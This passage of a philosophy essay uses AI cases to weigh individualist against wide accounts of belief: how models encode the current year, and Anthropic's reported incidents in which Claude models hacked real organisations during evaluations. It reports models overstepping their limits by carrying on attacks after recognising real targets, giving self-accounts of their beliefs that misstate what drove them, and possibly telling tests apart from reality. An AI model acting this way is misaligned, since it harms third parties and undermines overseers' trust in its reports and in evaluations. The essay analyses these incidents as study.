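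Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) that language models treat some year as the present in at least two separate ways. One is through verb tense. A model will probably continue "In 1960 there" with "was" or "were", and "In 2040 there" with "is", "are" or "will". The researchers identified the first year for which the present and future verbs together were more probable than the past ones. In 13 models that had only gone through the first stage of training, that year was on average 0.85 years away from the date when the training text ended.

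The other way shows up when someone asks for the current year directly, or asks for a story that begins with it. After the first stage of training, one small model answered ten such requests with very different years. After further training on sample conversations, it consistently answered 2023, the year its training text ended. When the researchers trained it on those conversations with 200 added to the years, it answered 2223, but its verbs still switched from past to present tense at 2022.

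Putting the date in a model's prompt had a similarly uneven effect. The researchers tried 351 years in the prompt of a small model trained on prompts that include a year. The model named the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verbs switched at the right year only 1.7% of the time. When the prompt gave the year as 2058, the model named 2058, but its verbs switched at 2030. Some larger and newer models did better, but the best got the verbs right for only 53.3% of the years.

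So it is a simplification to say that such a model believes it is 2023. Its verb tenses and its direct answers can imply different present years, and they seem to depend on different processes inside the model. In this respect, the model resembles the person who can dial a colleague's number but can't recite it. The researchers could change the tense by swapping the value of a single direction in the activations for another year's, but they found no consistent mechanism behind the direct answers.

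None of this settles what "current" refers to. A patient who wakes from a two-year coma in 2025 and says that the current year is 2023 is talking about 2025 and is mistaken. If she had been talking about 2023, she would have been right. In the same way, the model can treat 2023 as the present while its word "current" refers to the day of use. That seems the better description of the second answer about the prime minister, which was a wrong answer about June 2025.

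Real conversations a year apart are seldom as alike as these. Many chatbots have the date in their prompt or can search the web, and people writing in 2025 mention things nobody had heard of in 2024. Any such detail would change the activations. The main exception is a short, undated question asked in both years to a model without tools, which is the closest case in this section to a pair of true duplicates.

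### An exercise with an open connection

A model can also be wrong about whether its surroundings are real. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a model in these tests receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a piece of secret information from another machine. The prompts stated that the environment was a simulation and that the model had no internet access. In fact the machines could reach the internet, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests.

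The models write out reasoning before they act, so there is a record of how they described their targets:

- Mythos 5 considered whether it had reached the real internet and noted that its next step would then be a real attack. It decided that the environment was simulated and never seriously reconsidered.
- An unreleased research model tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. Much later it recognised a real company and stopped.
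- Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real but carried on. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

One of Mythos 5's reasons was the date on the machines, which was in 2026. According to Anthropic, the model took this date as proof that someone had staged the environment, but the date was correct. If Claude models, like the models van Adrichem and colleagues studied, treat a year near the end of their training text as the present, they could take a correct date as a sign that the environment is fake. This is only a possible explanation, because the study covered other models, most of them much smaller.

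In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents to the models' "false belief" that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It withdrew some of this explanation in September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic regrets making such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed. It also reports a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. That model never described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, but it usually treated the machines as part of the exercise.

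Anthropic had reason to doubt Mythos 5's account of itself. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the replies the model had received, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the replies to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence this way in only about 1% of its steps.

Anthropic also edited earlier text in the record and restarted the model from later points. At one such point, the model was about to commit itself to a harmful plan. When Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without these signs. It stopped continuing by the same route only when it was told outright that the machine it had reached was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way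 to do the same thing in 22% of runs.

If a belief that the target was simulated had guided the model, we might expect the model to be more cautious when the evidence for simulation was weaker. One explanation is that the model had merely *accepted* that it was in a simulation, in Bratman's sense, because this let it continue the task. But the 88% is the share of runs in which the model wrote that the internet *might* be real, not a measure of its confidence. A reckless agent might believe that its target is probably simulated and stop only when it is certain that the target is real. Anthropic also used tools that translate activations into words, and their output sometimes indicated "this is real" where the model described the environment as simulated in its reasoning. The company considers this weak evidence because the tools can produce false output.

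Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents. METR published a report on Anthropic in November 2026, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from the investigation.

### Where the exercise and the real internet part ways

To turn the incident into a thought experiment, suppose that testers run the same exercise twice. In one run, the machine at the far end belongs to a real company. In the other, it is a perfect imitation that sends back exactly the same characters. The model's states match throughout, and in both runs it writes "this is a simulation". The sentence is false in the run with the real company and true in the run with the imitation. (SHRDLU was the opposite case, since it reported on blocks as if they were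 real when they were only entries in memory.)

The result is again only the weaker one, because the word "this" picks out a different environment in each run. A difference in training could have a deeper effect. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, including mock websites. Suppose two models end up with the same weights, although one was trained on mock websites and the other on real ones that behaved identically. On a theory that ties content to what a state tracked during training, the same state might represent a mock payment page in one model and a real one in the other. The two models might then disagree about the same page while printing the same words. This is less plausible for an actual Claude model, because it also learned about payment pages from people's writing about real ones.

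The actual incidents were less like a pair of duplicates than the imagined runs were. A model's starting prompt was the same as it would have been in a sealed exercise, but the internet then returned replies that no simulation had been built to produce. Mythos 5's input did contain evidence of its surroundings, as the 79% figure indicates. By the time the model acted, the difference between exercise and reality was therefore partly internal to it, so an individualist can use that difference to explain its behavior.

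Anthropic later built simulated versions of the exercise and ran several models in them. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and in all of those runs its reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way. As Anthropic points out, this conclusion was correct. It is therefore hard to tell whether a model that behaves badly in a test would do the same outside the test, since it may have noticed a difference that the testers failed to remove.

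### A patient nobody has met

The target in Opus 4.7's exercise was an invented company. Before the model came across the real one, was it thinking about anything?

Tests of the hospital model would raise the same question. Suppose the engineer writes notes about an invented patient, Mrs Lind, who is allergic to penicillin, and the model advises against giving her the drug. A year later a real Mrs Lind arrives, and by coincidence the staff type identical notes. The model gives the same advice, but now it concerns a particular woman, whereas in the test it concerned no one.

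It is hard to accept that the model had no belief at all in the test just because the person in question did not exist. The state in the test leads to the same advice and inferences as the one on the ward, and we don't usually say that chemists who explained burning by phlogiston had no beliefs about it. If a belief about a particular person required that person to exist, internal duplicates would differ in whether they had a belief, as Davidson thought he and the Swampman did.

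It is more plausible that the model has a belief during the test but that the belief isn't about anybody. The model might believe that there is a patient called Mrs Lind who is allergic to penicillin, which is false because there is no such patient. Or we could treat the engineer's notes as a story and Mrs Lind as a character in it. The belief would then be true in the story, just as it is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories that Holmes lives in Baker Street. The engineer will mark the answer as correct on either account, because she is checking it against the notes.

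An individualist can say that the copy on the ward has the same belief as the copy in the test, and that on the ward the belief happens to fit a real woman. An anti-individualist will answer that the ward copy's belief is about her in particular. The history of the name supports this answer. In the test, the name traces back to the engineer, who made the patient up. If another Mrs Lind lived across the road from the hospital, the test answer would not be about her, even if she too were allergic to penicillin.

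The same reasoning applies to the invented company. The prompt's statements were about that company, not the real one with a nearly identical name. When Opus 4.7 came across the real company, it conflated the two. Pierre's confusion was the reverse, since he had two names for one city and didn't realise that they referred to the same place.

A name can also change what a model does. Anthropic restarted the research model from the point where it had recognised a real company. With the record unaltered, it backed off within ten steps in 5.5% of runs. When the researchers replaced the company's name with an invented one, or made other details look fake, it never backed off. The difference is small. The model received a different name, so its activations were different too. It was presumably responding to whether the name seemed familiar, and a real company too obscure to appear in its training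 text might have had no more effect than an invented one.

Invented cases often differ from real ones in other ways. Test notes may be tidier than those a nurse would write on a night shift, and two sets of notes would rarely match as exactly as those about Mrs Lind. Anthropic used a language model to write the messages from simulated people in its simulations, and it mentions that they can read that way.

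### Two explanations of each case

Here is how an individualist might explain the three cases, beside an explanation that uses facts about the surroundings.

| Case | Individualist explanation | Wide explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The prime minister | The prompt gave no date, and the model's weights connect the office most strongly with Sunak. | The model learned who was prime minister in 2023. This was still correct in June 2024 but out of date in June 2025. |
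| The exercise | The prompt described a simulation, and the model treated what it reached as part of the exercise. | The testers left a connection open, and the model broke into a real company that it took to be part of the exercise. |
| Mrs Lind | The notes described an allergy, and the model treats an allergy as a reason to avoid a drug. | On the ward, the model warned staff about a danger to a real woman. In the test, nobody was in danger. |

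The individualist explanation is better for predicting the next output in all three cases, because calculating the next token doesn't require knowing who is prime minister, who owns the machine or whether Mrs Lind exists. Anthropic's experiments depended on this. When Anthropic restarted the models and let them run for several steps, another Claude model wrote the replies, so the researchers could study an attack on a real company without contacting any real company.

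The individualist still has to identify the right internal state. For Opus 4.7, the important state was whether it took itself to have permission. When Anthropic restarted it from the unaltered record, it acted against the company in about 69% of runs. Adding a registration record that showed a long-established business left the rate almost unchanged at 67%. A notice that access was forbidden reduced the rate to 23%, and a note from the operator saying the same reduced it to zero. What Mythos 5 wrote about its surroundings was a poor guide to what it would do. As Williamson's argument about the burglar suggests, facts about the surroundings also become useful over many steps, because the surroundings supply the next piece of text.

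Describing what the models did requires the wide explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that they had "hacked into three other organizations", which is true regardless of what the models took their targets to be. In a perfect imitation of the incident, the models would have produced the same tokens without breaking into any organization, and Anthropic would have had no organization to notify. Similarly, "it gave an out-of-date answer" is true of the model in June 2025 but not in June 2024. An individualist can insist that the model performed the same action each time and that only the consequences differed, but that description would be of little use to the companies, which wanted to know whether anyone had been in their systems.

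Responsibility is harder, because it depends on both what happened and what the agent had reason to think. Anthropic's two reports show why the wide description isn't enough. Between July and September, the company's account of what had happened to the three organisations stayed much the same, but its judgement of the models became harsher. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' training to behave as intended. In September it criticised the models for biased reasoning and recklessness. The new evidence mostly concerned the models' inputs and their responses to them, all of which duplicates share.

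If testers ran the exercise once against a real company and once against a perfect imitation, the model's reasoning would deserve the same criticism both times. Only the run against the real company would give anyone a claim for damages, and it would be against the people who set up the test. They could have found out that the connection was open, but they had told the model it was closed. Collin Hogue-Spears, a security specialist quoted in SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, concludes that the infrastructure has to enforce permission, which can't depend on how a model interprets its situation.

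The other two cases call for a similar division. A company that offers a model without telling it the date is in a much better position than the model to know that a year has passed. If the engineer leaves the invented Mrs Lind's notes in the live system, and a nurse then withholds penicillin from a real Mrs Lind who needs it, the mistake is the engineer's, since the model reasoned from those notes as it should have.
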